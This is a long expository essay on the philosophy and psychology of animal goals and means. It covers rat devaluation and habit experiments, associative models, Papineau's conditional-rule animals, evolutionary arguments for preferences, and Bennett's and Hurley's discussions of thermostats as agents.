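Changes in appetite have the same delayed effect as illness. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press for a new food, either high-protein pellets or a starchy solution. When he made some of them hungry and tested them with no food given for pressing, they pressed no more than the rats that were still well fed. Rats that had already eaten the new food while hungry did adjust their pressing. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found the same effect when they reduced rats' hunger. The rats went on pressing as before unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry.

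The change from hunger to thirst works the same way. Heyes and Dickinson used it as their example of a misleading test. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes a version in which hungry rats learnt to earn sugar water with one action and food pellets with another. Once thirsty, they favoured the sugar water only if they had drunk it while thirsty before.

These results bear on Sterelny's suggestion that a drive, such as hunger, could explain behavior that we are inclined to explain by a desire. If hunger itself drove the lever pressing, an increase in hunger should have increased it. Instead, the rat seems to rely on a stored value for the particular food, which doesn't change until the rat eats that food at its new level of hunger. Hunger still affects the pressing indirectly, by changing how good the food tastes and therefore what value the rat stores. *Motivational control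 of goal-directed action* likens this process to the "cathexes" of the psychologist Edward Tolman, who proposed in 1949 that animals have to learn which objects satisfy which needs.

Some evidence seems to point the other way. Rats that had only ever found very salty water disgusting were drawn to a signal for it as soon as experimenters deprived them of salt, although they had never tasted salt water in that state. But these rats were responding to a signal, not working for the salt water. Dickinson and Balleine had already argued that a change in bodily state directly affects responses to signals, but affects actions that an animal performs for their consequences only indirectly, through tasting. If so, a rat has at least two ways of evaluating salt water, which can give different results.

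Studies of brain damage provide more evidence about the kind of value that guides actions. In *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, Balleine and Dickinson (2000) damaged a region of rats' brains that deals with taste. These rats learnt to press levers and pull chains for food as well as other rats did. After eating their fill of one food, however, they were worse than other rats at cutting back on the action that earned it when they were tested without food. They could adjust when the food was there. Apparently, they could still tell that they had had enough of a food when it was in their mouths, but had trouble recalling this when deciding whether to work for it.

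Damage to another region, the basolateral amygdala, impairs performance on both kinds of test. Rats with this damage adjust poorly when a food is devalued, and they keep responding when food comes just as often without any action. This is probably because the region helps rats remember foods by their particular look, smell and taste. A rat that can't keep pellets and sugar water apart in memory can't store a lower value for just one of them, or record that the lever gives one and the chain gives the other. The value of a goal and the knowledge of how to reach it can change independently, but both depend on some representation of the outcome.

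### How an action becomes a habit

Rats press a lever less for a devalued food, but they don't stop. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture notes in philosophy, attributes this to two processes that contribute to the same action. On this account, pressing is partly goal-directed and partly a habit, which is learned behaviour that a situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is now worth. Neither process would explain the result alone, because a rat that pressed only to get the food would stop once it no longer wanted it, and devaluation would have no effect on a rat that pressed only because it saw the lever.

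The mixture changes with training. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After he made the food unwanted, the first group pressed less in the test without food, but the second group did not. The heavily trained rats wanted the food as little as the others did and would refuse it when offered, but they pressed anyway.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a correlation between how much it responds and how much food it gets, rather than from sheer repetition. Suppose a lever delivers one pellet for every ten presses, on average. Ten presses a minute bring one pellet a minute and twenty bring two, so the rat can notice that pressing more brings more food. Suppose instead that the lever delivers a pellet for the first press after a delay that averages one minute. Ten presses a minute bring about one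 pellet a minute, and so do twenty. Habits form more easily under the second arrangement. They also form when a rat has practised so much that it presses at a steady high rate, because it then has little experience of what happens when it presses less.

*A theory of actions and habits* (2019) turned this idea into a mathematical model. In simplified form, it has two terms:

tendency to press = (experienced correlation × value of the food) + strength of the habit

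Suppose, with invented figures, that a food is worth 1. For a rat early in training, the correlation might be 0.8 and the habit 0.1, giving a tendency of 0.9. For another rat, after long training, they might be 0.1 and 0.8, which also gives 0.9. The two rats would press at the same rate, but for different reasons. If the food then lost all its value, the first rat's tendency would fall to 0.1, so it would still press a little, and the second's would fall only to 0.8.

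If the two terms stand for different processes in the rat, it should be possible to remove either one and leave the other working. Killcross and Coutureau did this in 2003 by damaging one of two neighbouring areas at the front of rats' brains. Each rat had long training on one response and short training on another. After eating their fill of a food, intact rats cut back on the response with short training but kept up the one with long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area kept up both, as though they had only habits, while rats with damage to the infralimbic area cut back on both, as though they had formed no habits.

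Forming a habit does not seem to erase what the rat knew. In *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action*, Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020) trained rats until devaluation no longer affected their pressing, then found that unexpected food could make it sensitive to devaluation again. Such a surprise gives a rat little information about what the lever used to produce, so it is more likely that the rat still had that information but it had stopped controlling the behaviour. The same may be true of the pigeon that keeps pecking.

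Long training does not always produce habits, even in rats, as Rescorla and Colwill reported in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (1985). In people, it has proved very hard to produce habits this way. A 2009 study reported them in volunteers who had practised pressing buttons for snacks over three days. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues published five experiments in which longer practice failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation. Two were attempts to repeat the 2009 study, and the other three used different tasks, in which people worked to gain rewards or to avoid something unpleasant.

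The failures mean that we can't infer that a person's behaviour has become a habit from how often they have repeated it, and they are a reason for caution in applying Adams's result with rats to people. Few psychologists would conclude from them that people don't have habits. A few days of pressing buttons is very little practice compared with years of driving to the same shop. Volunteers who have just learnt that a snack is no longer worth having may also suspect that the experimenter is watching how they respond.

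Children have provided better examples of failure on this kind of test. Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) taught children between one and four years old to touch pictures on a screen to see different cartoon clips, then played one of the clips until the children were bored with it. In a test without clips, the older children were less inclined to touch the picture that had produced the boring clip, but the youngest were not. It would be odd to infer that the youngest children had no desires, since they may have been slow to connect a picture with its clip, or have found it hard to leave a picture alone.

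In a 2011 study of preschool children, Klossek and colleagues showed that the form of the training matters too. During training, some children could choose between two actions, each of which produced a different clip, while others had only one action available at a time. The experimenters matched how often the two groups performed each action. After the children had grown bored with one clip, only those who had been able to choose preferred the action that produced the other. Dickinson's account predicts this, because a child who can choose keeps finding out what happens when she does not perform an action.

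### Linked associations

One can describe everything so far by saying that the rat believes pressing brings food and wants the food. There is also a way to get the same results from links between internal states, each of which does nothing except excite or inhibit the next. Psychologists call this the associative-cybernetic model. *Hierarchical Action Control* traces it to an idea of Thorndike's, which he did not build into his better-known theory of rewards. For a trained rat it works like this:

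1. The sight of the lever excites an urge to press, through a link that training has formed.
2. The urge to press excites a representation of the food that pressing has produced.
3. The representation of the food excites a record of how good it was when the rat last ate it.
4. If the food was good, this strengthens the urge, and the rat presses. If it was bad, it weakens the urge, and the rat holds back.

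Devaluation acts on step 3, since the record changes when the rat eats the food and finds it unpleasant. This explains incentive learning, which would be rather hard to explain if the rat reasoned from everything it had learnt about the food. A change in what the lever does acts on step 2. If the link in step 1 becomes strong enough to produce a press by itself, the rat has a habit.

The associative-cybernetic model also answers the psychologist Edwin Guthrie's complaint that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought". Knowing that pressing brings food does not by itself make the rat press the lever. In the model, the lever begins to excite a press before any representation of food comes in, so the food's value only has to encourage or restrain that press.

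De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, also consider the reverse link, from outcome to response. When a hungry person thinks of toast, the thought may call to mind putting bread in the toaster. Such a link could start behaviour even when no lever or toaster is in sight. But it would not by itself explain why an animal holds back, because thinking of a food it has come to hate could still call to mind the way to get it. According to *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming*, recent versions of the model therefore include both links, and use the one from response to outcome to evaluate an action's expected result.

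The model can't explain Hammond's result if the link between pressing and water grows stronger whenever water follows a press. Free water would then leave the link unchanged, because water followed presses as often as before. The model needs a better learning rule, and there are at least two possibilities. The cage itself may become associated with water, so that water after a press is no longer surprising and adds nothing to the link. Or the rat could track the correlation between its rate of pressing and its rate of reward, as in Dickinson's account of habits. Either rule would work, but each makes the link carry information about what difference pressing makes, which is close to what Heyes and Dickinson meant by an instrumental belief.

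### Whether the rat believes and wants

De Wit and Dickinson hold that associative theories can "capture cognitive belief-desire psychology". On this view, having the links is what it is for a rat to have the belief and the desire, so the two explanations don't compete. The objection is that an association, unlike a belief, doesn't specify how two things are related. "Salt" makes most people think of "pepper", but it doesn't make them believe that salt causes pepper. A link from pressing to food might likewise make the rat think of food without making it believe that pressing produces food.

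The objection is right about associations in general, but the rat's link between pressing and food has a more specific function. It weakens when pressing stops making a difference, even if food still follows each press. The rat uses the link only to decide whether to press based on the food's value, which would be a poor policy if pressing did not produce the food. A state that responds to evidence of a causal connection, and guides behaviour in a way that makes sense only if that connection exists, plausibly represents it. The link can also be wrong, as it is at the start of every extinction test, when the lever no longer produces food but the rat has not yet learned this.

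Starzak and Newen also hold that the information should be able to serve more than one desire, as the driver's knowledge of the river road did. The rats that went from hunger to thirst met this standard to a modest extent. They had learnt while hungry which action gave sugar water, and they used this to satisfy their thirst once they had found out that sugar water relieved thirst too. But in these experiments they could use the information only to perform the action or refrain from it. The driver could also use hers to give a stranger directions, so the rat's state is less belief-like than hers.

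The two explanations predict the same results for devaluation and contingency, so these tests can't decide between them. Calling associations the simpler explanation doesn't settle the matter either. In *Simple minds*, Heyes (2012) criticises researchers who overlook associative learning, but she is equally critical of those who assume that an associative explanation is always better than a more cognitive one. The predictions could differ if a rat had to use its information in a new way. For example, an experimenter might test whether a rat that knows what a lever produces treats another rat's pressing as a reason to look for food.

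The experiments are more decisive about how the rat's goals and means are arranged. If an experimenter lowers the value of sugar water but not of pellets, or makes the lever useless but not the chain, the rat adjusts the right behaviour each time. The rat therefore has a value for each food and a separate piece of information about each action, rather than just one state for goals in general and another for means in general, and any of them can change by itself. These results show what can vary independently, but the evidence about where it is stored is much coarser. The damage to the insular cortex affected the memory of value in general, and no one has found a place in the rat that stores the value of sugar water but not that of pellets.

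## An animal controlled by conditional rules

We can't look inside a rat and see how it stores what it knows about a lever, so philosophers have also imagined an animal so simple that we know exactly what controls it. They then ask what we would have to add for it to have both a goal and a way of reaching it.

### From "do B" to a drive

Suppose a fish swims with its mouth open, whatever is happening around it. It follows the rule "do B". A fish that snaps whenever a dark speck drifts past follows a conditional rule, "in condition C, do B". If it snaps at specks only when it is hungry, its rule is "in C with drive D active, do B". The rule has the same form whether the fish inherited it from ancestors that fed by snapping at specks or learnt it because food followed when it snapped.

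In *Human Minds*, the philosopher David Papineau discusses rules that include a drive when asking what distinguishes human reasoning from that of other animals. He thinks that even a fish with such a rule represents causes and effects. Its hunger represents food, because the function of hunger is to produce behaviour that gets food. Its disposition to snap at specks represents that snapping at specks produces food, because the disposition can perform its biological function only if that is true. Both claims rest on teleosemantics, the theory that a state's content depends on what must be true for the state to perform its function. If the fish snaps at an angler's fly, its disposition has misrepresented the world.

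An obvious objection is that the fish has only know-how, since nothing in it resembles a sentence about snapping and food. Papineau replies that a disposition must have some physical basis in the animal, and that this basis works together with the fish's other states much as a belief would in a practical syllogism:

- Drive: get food.
- Perception: there is a speck.
- Disposition: snapping at specks gets food.
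- Action: the fish snaps.

The reply shows that a disposition can carry information that helps to produce a suitable action. But the information is still implicit, because the fish can use it only to snap. Papineau accepts that this is a serious limitation and invents another animal to show its consequences.

### The primate and the apple tree

When this imaginary primate is hungry, it shakes apple trees and eats what falls. When a predator threatens it, it throws any apples within reach. One day a predator appears when there is an apple tree nearby but no apples on the ground. The primate has the information that shaking a tree produces apples and that throwing apples drives predators away. It still does not shake the tree, because only hunger triggers the shaking.

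Evolution could solve this problem if some of the primate's ancestors happened to shake trees when predators appeared, and survived more often as a result. A trainer could solve it by rewarding the primate for doing the same. In either case the primate would gain a new rule, "when a predator threatens, shake the tree", without working it out from the two rules it already had.

Papineau first proposed that no non-human animal does B to get O in a given situation unless it or its ancestors have already got O by doing B in that situation. He then gives a counterexample. A hungry dog approaches food when it sees it. If a bell regularly sounds before food arrives, the dog will come to approach when it hears the bell, even if neither it nor its ancestors ever gained anything by walking toward the sound of a bell. The dog's association between bell and food has combined with its disposition to approach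 food. Papineau is willing to call this an inference from "food follows the bell" and "approaching food leads to eating" to "approaching when the bell sounds leads to eating".

The dog has applied an old means to a new occasion, since it had always got to eat by approaching. But the rats that had learnt to pull a chain for sugar water while hungry, and later pulled it when thirsty, were using a means that had never relieved their thirst before. Dickinson concluded that they must have combined two sentence-like pieces of information. Papineau agrees that they made an inference but thinks they could have made it with dispositions alone. His explanation relies on secondary reinforcement, in which an animal comes to want one thing because it has regularly preceded another that the animal already wants. For example, an animal that always passes a certain landmark on the way to its food will come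 to value passing the landmark. On this account, the hungry rats came to want sugar water for itself, and acquired the rule "when wanting sugar water, pull the chain". Drinking sugar water while thirsty then linked thirst to that acquired want. From then on, thirst activated the want, which led the rats to pull the chain.

In a footnote, Papineau admits that this also changes what he should say about the primate. If hunger has given the primate an acquired desire to have apples to hand, it will shake trees whenever it has that desire. A predator may also arouse the desire, and the primate will then shake the tree when threatened. So the original primate lacked a goal between its drives and its behaviour. If having apples were itself a goal, the same shaking could serve both hunger and fear.

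It is less clear what such an animal could learn by watching others. Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think*, argued that humans can learn a new means by observation, while animals learn means only from their own experience or that of their ancestors. Seeing another animal get food does not reward the observer for anything it has done. At best, the observer associates what it sees with food and so approaches. Papineau illustrates this with a third-hand story about monkeys in Puerto Rico whose trainers sometimes put coconuts in the camp fire until they burst. The monkeys ate the coconut but apparently didn't copy the trainers, and when one monkey somehow picked up the trick, the others didn't copy it either. Camp and Shupe, in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*, mention a better documented case, in which only one rhesus monkey in a troop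 of about a thousand could open the local coconuts, by carrying them to a concrete dock and tossing them in a particular way. This fits Papineau's proposal, but we would also expect it if the toss is hard to do. Papineau had become more cautious by the time he wrote *Human Minds*, which he describes as the story of a failure, because for each limit he proposed, he found animals that exceeded it.

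### Where the goal separates from the rule

The fish that snaps at every speck has no state directed at food apart from the rule itself. An observer might say it snaps to get food, and that is what snapping is for, but if the fish lost the rule, nothing would be left to make it try something else. More rules of the same form wouldn't give it a separate state directed at food. With the rule "when weed is in front of a speck, swim round the weed", the fish would change course at an obstacle and still get the speck, but each movement would just be a response to what it saw at that moment.

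A rule that includes a drive, such as hunger, already involves a separable goal state, because the drive and the disposition to act can each change while the other stays the same. A fish that has eaten its fill is no longer hungry but keeps the disposition to snap at specks when it is hungry again. If snapping stops working and the fish can learn, it can lose that disposition and stay hungry.

If the fish has only one rule, "when there is a speck and the stomach is empty, snap", it is hard to show that hunger is more than another condition in that rule. Treating hunger as just a condition is much less convincing if the same hunger also makes the fish search the gravel and follow other fish, since these behaviours may have nothing in common except that they get food. Hunger is a drive because its function is to get food by whichever of these behaviours suits the occasion.

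Perceptions can also become independent of particular behaviours. In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Papineau (2004) discusses an animal that recognises a fruit tree and uses this to find shade when hot and food when hungry. He calls a perception belief-like when it leads to different behaviour in combination with different drives. Sterelny's earlier, broader test counts the responses a perception can lead to. For example, a vervet monkey that sees an eagle may hide, prepare to fight or become more alert. But as Sterelny noted, the monkey may have separate perceptions of near and distant eagles, each tied to one response. Papineau's test avoids this difficulty because the perception stays the same while the drive changes.

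Many animals may fail his test. A frog uses different kinds of visual information to catch prey, to avoid obstacles and to jump away from looming threats, and damage to its visual system can remove one of these abilities without the others. Animals that learn may also fail if they learn only to respond to a signal. But the rats that stopped working for food they no longer wanted had also registered what their actions produced. When such a rat hears a bell, it might press a lever if it is hungry and pull a chain if it is thirsty.

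However, Papineau thinks that most animals can use their knowledge of what their behaviour achieves only in performing that behaviour. If a rat's information that pressing a lever produces food consists in its disposition to press when hungry, the rat can show that it has this information only by pressing. It can't use the information to predict what will happen when another rat presses, or to choose a cage with a lever over one without. So an animal's goals may be separate from its rules even though its knowledge of means consists only in those rules.

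### Fifty rules or one map

The difference matters most when something in the animal's surroundings changes. For example, a goat might have a ravine running through her range. She visits five places on each side, but everything she wants is on the far side, with grass, water, salt, shade and a safe ledge to sleep on each in a different place. She can use an upper or a lower crossing, and both lead to the meadow where the grass grows. The upper crossing is quicker from everywhere on the near side.

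If the goat is controlled by conditional rules, she needs one for each combination of place and goal, such as "if at the thorn bush and thirsty, take the upper crossing to the spring". With five goals and ten places, she needs 50 rules. She could instead have a map of her range and a way to work out routes. The map would record which places are connected by paths and where to find each thing she wants.

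| What changes | Rules to alter or add | Map entries to alter or add |
|---|---|---|
| A rockfall blocks the upper crossing | 25 | 1 |
| The spring dries up and water appears in another of the ten places | Up to 10 | 1 |
| She acquires a sixth goal, which one of the ten places satisfies | 10 | 1 |

The rockfall affects 25 rules because she has one for each combination of the five places on the near side and the five goals, and all of them take her to the upper crossing. If she finds the rockfall on her way from the thorn bush to the spring, experience can correct the rule she was following, but the other 24 stay the same. The next time she sets out from the thorn bush for salt, she will go to the blocked crossing again. A goat with a map removes one path from it and then avoids that path wherever she starts and whatever she wants.

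An acquired desire of the kind Papineau describes would put the goat in between. Suppose that wanting anything on the far side makes her want to be in the meadow first. She then needs only one rule for each place on the near side, such as "at the thorn bush, wanting to be in the meadow, take the upper crossing", and her rules for the far side can guide her from the meadow. The rockfall would now affect only five rules. If she learnt at the thorn bush, while thirsty, that the crossing was blocked, she would also avoid it from there when she wanted salt, but she would still try it from the other near-side places. An experimenter could learn a good deal about how an animal stores its means by testing whether what it learns carries over to other goals, to other starting places, or to both.

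### Wanting two things at once

The table leaves out occasions when the goat wants two things at once. Five goals make ten pairs, so a rule for each pair in each of the ten places would add 100 rules. Blending the behaviours for the two goals in a pair would take far fewer rules, but this often doesn't work.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a rat that can see a big cheese straight ahead, a small blue cheese to the left of the direct path, and a small pink one to the right. The rat's best route curves left if it wants the big cheese and the blue one, and right if it wants the big cheese and the pink one. Averaging the two routes takes the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. But a rat that combined the two goals would want all three cheeses, and its best route would go to one small cheese, then the other, then the big one.

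In Abel and Ho's notation, π\*(A) is the best behaviour for goal A, and ⊕ combines two goals or two behaviours. The example shows that combining the best behaviours for two goals, π\*(A) ⊕ π\*(B), can differ from the best behaviour for the combined goal, π\*(A ⊕ B). The rat gets all the cheese by the best route only if it combines the goals before working out what to do.

Instead of averaging the two behaviours, the rat could carry out one and then the other. It would get all three cheeses, though it would visit the big one twice. Doing one after the other works less well in Abel and Ho's other example, where someone wants to run the Boston marathon and also avoid injury, because she needs to avoid injury while she prepares for and runs the race. She has to change how she trains by lengthening her practice runs gradually, and if she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she can add that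 too. Abel and Ho say this ability to combine goals with new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. An animal that can store only finished rules lacks it, because once a rule is formed, the goal and knowledge that went into it are no longer available to combine with anything else.

### What an animal gains from beliefs and preferences

These advantages don't show that evolution would favour representing goals and means separately. Rules are quick to use, whereas an animal with a map has to find a route before it can move.

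As *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* explains, the account most widely accepted among philosophers is Sterelny and Godfrey-Smith's, which holds that beliefs and desires evolved because they make behaviour more flexible than reflexes do. This flexibility is useful where appearances are unreliable. Cuckoo eggs, for example, can look very like a reed-warbler's own, so a warbler does better if it rejects eggs more readily after seeing a cuckoo nearby. But Sterelny thinks this argument works better for beliefs than for preferences, by which he means desire-like states that represent the outcome an animal aims at. Unlike other organisms, an animal's own body gains nothing by misleading it. If its signals of hunger and thirst are reliable, a fixed ranking of drives may be all the animal needs. Sterelny therefore thinks preferences appeared late, perhaps only in the human lineage.

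Papineau doubts that preferences and drives are very different. Sterelny thinks that preferences can concern the outside world, while drives regulate the body, but Papineau points out that the male sex drive is aimed at fertilising eggs, whatever internal mechanism turns it on and off. Sterelny also thinks that preferences let animals learn new wants, but secondary reinforcement, which is common in birds and mammals, does this too. And if a mating chimpanzee stifles its cries to avoid detection, two drives may be acting at once, since it can mate and keep quiet at the same time. Papineau concludes that people can value more things than other animals because they can represent more things, not because they have a special kind of motivation. This seems right about the existence of a goal state, but it doesn't explain how an animal chooses when its drives call for incompatible behaviours.

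The philosopher Armin Schulz puts less weight on flexibility and more on efficiency. *Efficient Cognition* (Schulz 2018) contrasts behaviour that perception triggers directly with behaviour that depends on representations. If a shadow, a rustle and an alarm call can all mean a predator, an animal can connect each of them to each of its defences, or connect them all to one inner state that stands for a predator and connect that state to each defence. The shared state reduces the number of links, as in Hurley's count of connections. Schulz's summary, *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, adds that the animal then has fewer associations to change when its surroundings change, and can use its neural resources more efficiently.

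According to *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making*, desires save effort by drawing on patterns in how an animal reacts, rather than patterns in the states of the world it reacts to. The goat's ten rules for thirst send her in different directions, but every route ends at the spring. A single state that represents being at the spring captures what the ten rules have in common, provided she can use it to find a suitable route.

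The argument is weakest at that proviso. A reviewer of *Efficient Cognition* objects that streamlining the connections between perception and behaviour is not enough by itself to make Schulz's case. The goat example shows why this objection might be right. A map reduces what she has to store and correct, but she has to work out a route each time she uses it. If her range stayed the same for generations and she had only two goals, 20 rules would probably serve her better than a map. But if rockfalls were common, the map would soon save her more effort in correcting rules than it took to work out routes. So economy can explain why some animals represent goals and means separately, but to tell whether it explains this in a given animal, we need to know how many goals the animal has and how often its surroundings change.

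In *The Descent of Preferences*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2018) defines a preference as a state that represents how valuable an available action or outcome is expected to be. Its function is to help an animal choose efficiently. He expects preferences to evolve only when the animal can use the same parts of its body for different purposes, the relevant facts are not obvious from simple cues, and the gains outweigh the resources needed to build and run the system. A car's airbag doesn't need preferences because it does only one thing. An animal can also resolve some conflicts between behaviours without preferences. Some sea slugs would eat their own eggs, but while laying them they release a hormone that suppresses eating, so they spare the eggs without comparing the value of a meal with the value of their offspring.

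Spurrett rejects Sterelny's view that the inside of the body is easy to read. Taste receptors for sugar also respond to sweeteners with no food value, and no single sensor can detect an animal's need for warmth. On a human face, cold receptors outnumber warmth receptors by about eight to one on the nose and four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain therefore has to combine many uneven signals. Spurrett also points out that a fixed ranking of drives can be wasteful. If safety always came before food, an animal would give up even a large meal to avoid a tiny risk.

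Some evidence suggests that brains store values of this kind. In experiments that Spurrett describes, Platt and Glimcher trained monkeys to choose between targets by moving their eyes, and rewarded them with juice. Before each movement, activity in the brain areas that control the eyes varied with how much juice the monkey could expect from it. But Spurrett doesn't expect any animal to have one complete and consistent list of values. An animal might rank its foods in fine detail and yet switch from feeding to fleeing whenever a threat passes some threshold.

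Spurrett also says that preferences in his sense need not represent goals, which limits what his argument can show about keeping goals and means apart. The goat might store a value of eight for taking the upper crossing when she is at the thorn bush and thirsty, and a value of five for taking the lower one. These values would help her choose well, but each merges what she wants with how she gets it. After the rockfall she would have to correct them one at a time, as she would her rules. An animal could therefore choose efficiently without keeping its goals separate from its means.

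### Whether a function can be a reason

Even if we knew every rule that controls an animal, we might still disagree about whether it acts for a reason. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, traces the disagreement to two views of what makes something an agent's reason. In his example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Sarah likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given flowers of any kind, so either fact could explain why the lilies would cheer her up. Suppose Ashwin acts only for the reason that she likes lilies. The two views differ on what makes that his reason.

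Mentalists, as Butterfill calls Davidson and others, explain Ashwin's reason by the content of his state of mind. On their view, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason because, for example, he acts on the belief that she likes them. Teleologists explain his reason by the function of his action. On Millikan's version, the action belongs to a type that has succeeded in the past because the people who received lilies liked them, and he does it now because of that history. Sarah's liking lilies is his reason because his action normally depends on it to succeed.

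Mentalists and Teleologists may agree in every case about which reason Ashwin acts on, because a Teleologist can also say that Ashwin believes Sarah likes lilies. She adds that his belief has this content because of the conditions under which the actions it causes normally succeed. Papineau likewise derives the content of the primate's disposition from the function of shaking trees. A Mentalist cannot define beliefs this way without circularity, because she has already used beliefs to determine the action's reasons.

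Butterfill thinks the Teleologist and the Mentalist are each right about a different kind of action. We often act sensibly without being aware of our reasons. Someone who runs for the last bus may not know whether she is running to get there before it leaves or so that the driver will see her and wait. She has a purpose, and there may be a particular fact without which she would not have run, but she need not have considered why running was a good idea. Butterfill calls such actions information-based but unreflective, and thinks the Teleologist explains them correctly. He agrees with the Mentalist about actions done for reasons, in which the agent acts partly because she is aware of something as a reason.

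Butterfill's evidence that animals like the Teleologist exist comes from rats that kept pressing for sugar water after it had been followed by illness, until they tasted it again. He argues that associations can't explain this, because a rat with an aversion to sugar water should press less straight away. However, the associative-cybernetic model already explains the delay. He anticipates that someone may find an associative explanation, and says the test would still matter because an animal could pass it without being able to think about reasons. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that rats are an example.

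Tom illustrates the Mentalist's kind of irrationality. He wants to impress his passenger, Ayesha, and overtakes recklessly although he knows that bad driving doesn't impress her. If Tom's reasons were just the conditions under which his action normally succeeds, they would all count in favour of overtaking, and we could not explain why overtaking is irrational. A man who mistakenly thought Ayesha admired reckless driving would be misguided but, unlike Tom, he would not be acting against his own view of what he should do.

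A Teleologist might answer that Tom has a second mechanism, whose function is to make him act on what he knows, and that this mechanism has failed. She could then distinguish him from the mistaken driver without giving awareness of reasons any special role. This works only if she can describe the second mechanism without assuming that Tom sees Ayesha's opinion of bad driving as a reason not to overtake. The difficulty doesn't arise for the primate. It may shake a tree that has no apples left, but it has no view about whether shaking is a good idea, so it cannot act against one. The function of its behaviour is enough to explain the shaking, even though the primate could never give that explanation itself.

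## Thermostats and agents that act on predictions

### A thermostat with two heaters

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C by turning on an electric heater when the temperature drops to 19 and turning it off at 21. If the room hasn't begun to warm up after ten minutes, for example because the heater has burned out, a relay inside the thermostat switches it to a gas heater from then on. This changes the means but not the target. The owner can also lower the target to 16 at bedtime by turning the dial, which doesn't affect the relay or which heater is used.

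The thermostat therefore satisfies the argument in steps and also supplies the reverse case that full separability requires. But few people would say that it believes the gas heater will warm the room. A dial and a relay are enough to provide separable states, so these states can't be what makes something an agent or gives it beliefs and desires.

### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks we can learn something from describing a thermostat in terms of beliefs and desires. The description roughly fits, because the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will make it warmer, and closes the switch. The description doesn't fit a vending machine even roughly. Ned Block described a machine that charges a dime for a Coke and, after someone puts in a nickel, enters a second state in which it charges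 only one more nickel. He compared this second state to a desire for a nickel. Bennett objects that nothing the machine does in that state is done because it "thinks" this will bring it a nickel.

He still concludes that the belief-desire account of the thermostat is false. A thermostat set to 68 °F closes its switch at 66 and opens it at 70, and we can explain this without mentioning 68 as a goal. Under what he calls the unity condition, a system has real beliefs and desires only if they unite a class of its behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers.

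A mechanistic generalisation, in Bennett's sense, links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement. A chameleon flicking out its tongue at a fly may seem to want the fly and to think that this is the way to get it. If we found that a simple causal link from the fly's position to the tongue's movement controlled all of this, most of us would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" Another animal might run, dig, climb or keep still to get food, in response to various sights, sounds and smells. These occasions share only the presence of evidence that something the animal can do will get it food. A chemical explanation of each movement might be deeper, but it would leave out this pattern, and we could not use it to predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow.

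Davidson worried that, under this condition, an animal could lose its beliefs and desires because a scientist discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replies that the condition depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anyone has discovered it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still want to catch them. Bennett agrees if the creature makes its one movement in response to many kinds of sensory clues, because the condition then holds. But if one kind of stimulus always triggers the movement, he sees little reason to credit the creature with any thoughts.

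Bennett treats the unity condition as a matter of degree, and the thermostat with two heaters meets it only slightly better than the one with a single heater. Its inputs are all temperatures and its outputs are all switches closing, so one short rule with a time limit covers everything it does.

But the condition may be easier to satisfy than he intended. Suppose different engineers fit a house with separate devices. One opens the blinds when the sun comes out, another shuts the windows when the wind gets up, and a third lights the boiler when a frost warning arrives. Each device follows its own fixed rule, and together they keep the house near 20 °C. Their inputs and movements have nothing in common except that they tend to maintain that temperature, so no generalisation of Bennett's mechanistic kind covers them all. Yet no state of the house sets the target, so an owner who wanted 16 °C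 would have to alter every device.

Bennett offers the unity condition as necessary but not sufficient for real beliefs and desires, so the house doesn't refute him. The house does show that the condition can't replace evidence of separable states. Its behaviour is varied enough, but it lacks a separable target, which the thermostat has even though its behaviour varies too little.

### Whether a thermostat can make a mistake

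Hurley finds a different fault in the thermostat. She grants that it exercises control, which she defines as maintaining a target value by adjusting internally for outside disturbances. It even has a simple form of the flexible relation between ends and means that she looks for in agents. But she thinks nothing it does could count as a mistake in pursuing one target rather than as the pursuit of another.

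For example, someone could wire a thermostat to turn on a cooling fan at 19 °C. We could say that it is pursuing 20 °C by the wrong means, or a much lower temperature by the right means. Its dispositions are the same on both descriptions. Hurley thinks an agent acts for reasons of its own only if there is a difference between its pursuing one goal by the wrong means and its pursuing another goal by the right means.

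She proposes two additions that together might supply the difference. The first is internal complexity, such as a forward model that predicts the results of an output before any feedback arrives. The system can then simulate several outputs and compare them. Hurley thinks this isn't enough by itself, because a wrong prediction is only a local fault that makes the system return to real feedback and retune the model. The second addition is a function, which evolution can provide. If a mechanism evolved to keep an animal warm, what it does can differ from what it is supposed to do, so the animal can make a mistake.

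Hurley asks whether the two together are enough and is "inclined to say yes", but admits she has no decisive argument. She also thinks conceptual thought would not solve the problem, because the problem also arises for people. A person who, like Hurley's monkey, reasons correctly about rank but not about trees may be making a mistake, or may be correctly following an odd rule that applies only to social matters.

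A manufactured thermostat has a function too, which its makers gave it. If the owner puts a lamp under the sensor, the sensor may read 25 °C, and the heater will stay off while the room cools to 12 °C. No part is broken, but the thermostat fails to perform its function because its information is wrong. This closely resembles a mistake about means, although the thermostat has no forward model.

Hurley could answer that the thermostat's function comes from its owner. If the owner only wanted to stop the pipes from freezing, 12 °C would be fine, and nothing about the thermostat determines what she wants. An animal's functions come from the history of its kind. This is a good answer, but it makes the source of the function, rather than internal complexity, the important difference between a thermostat and an animal.

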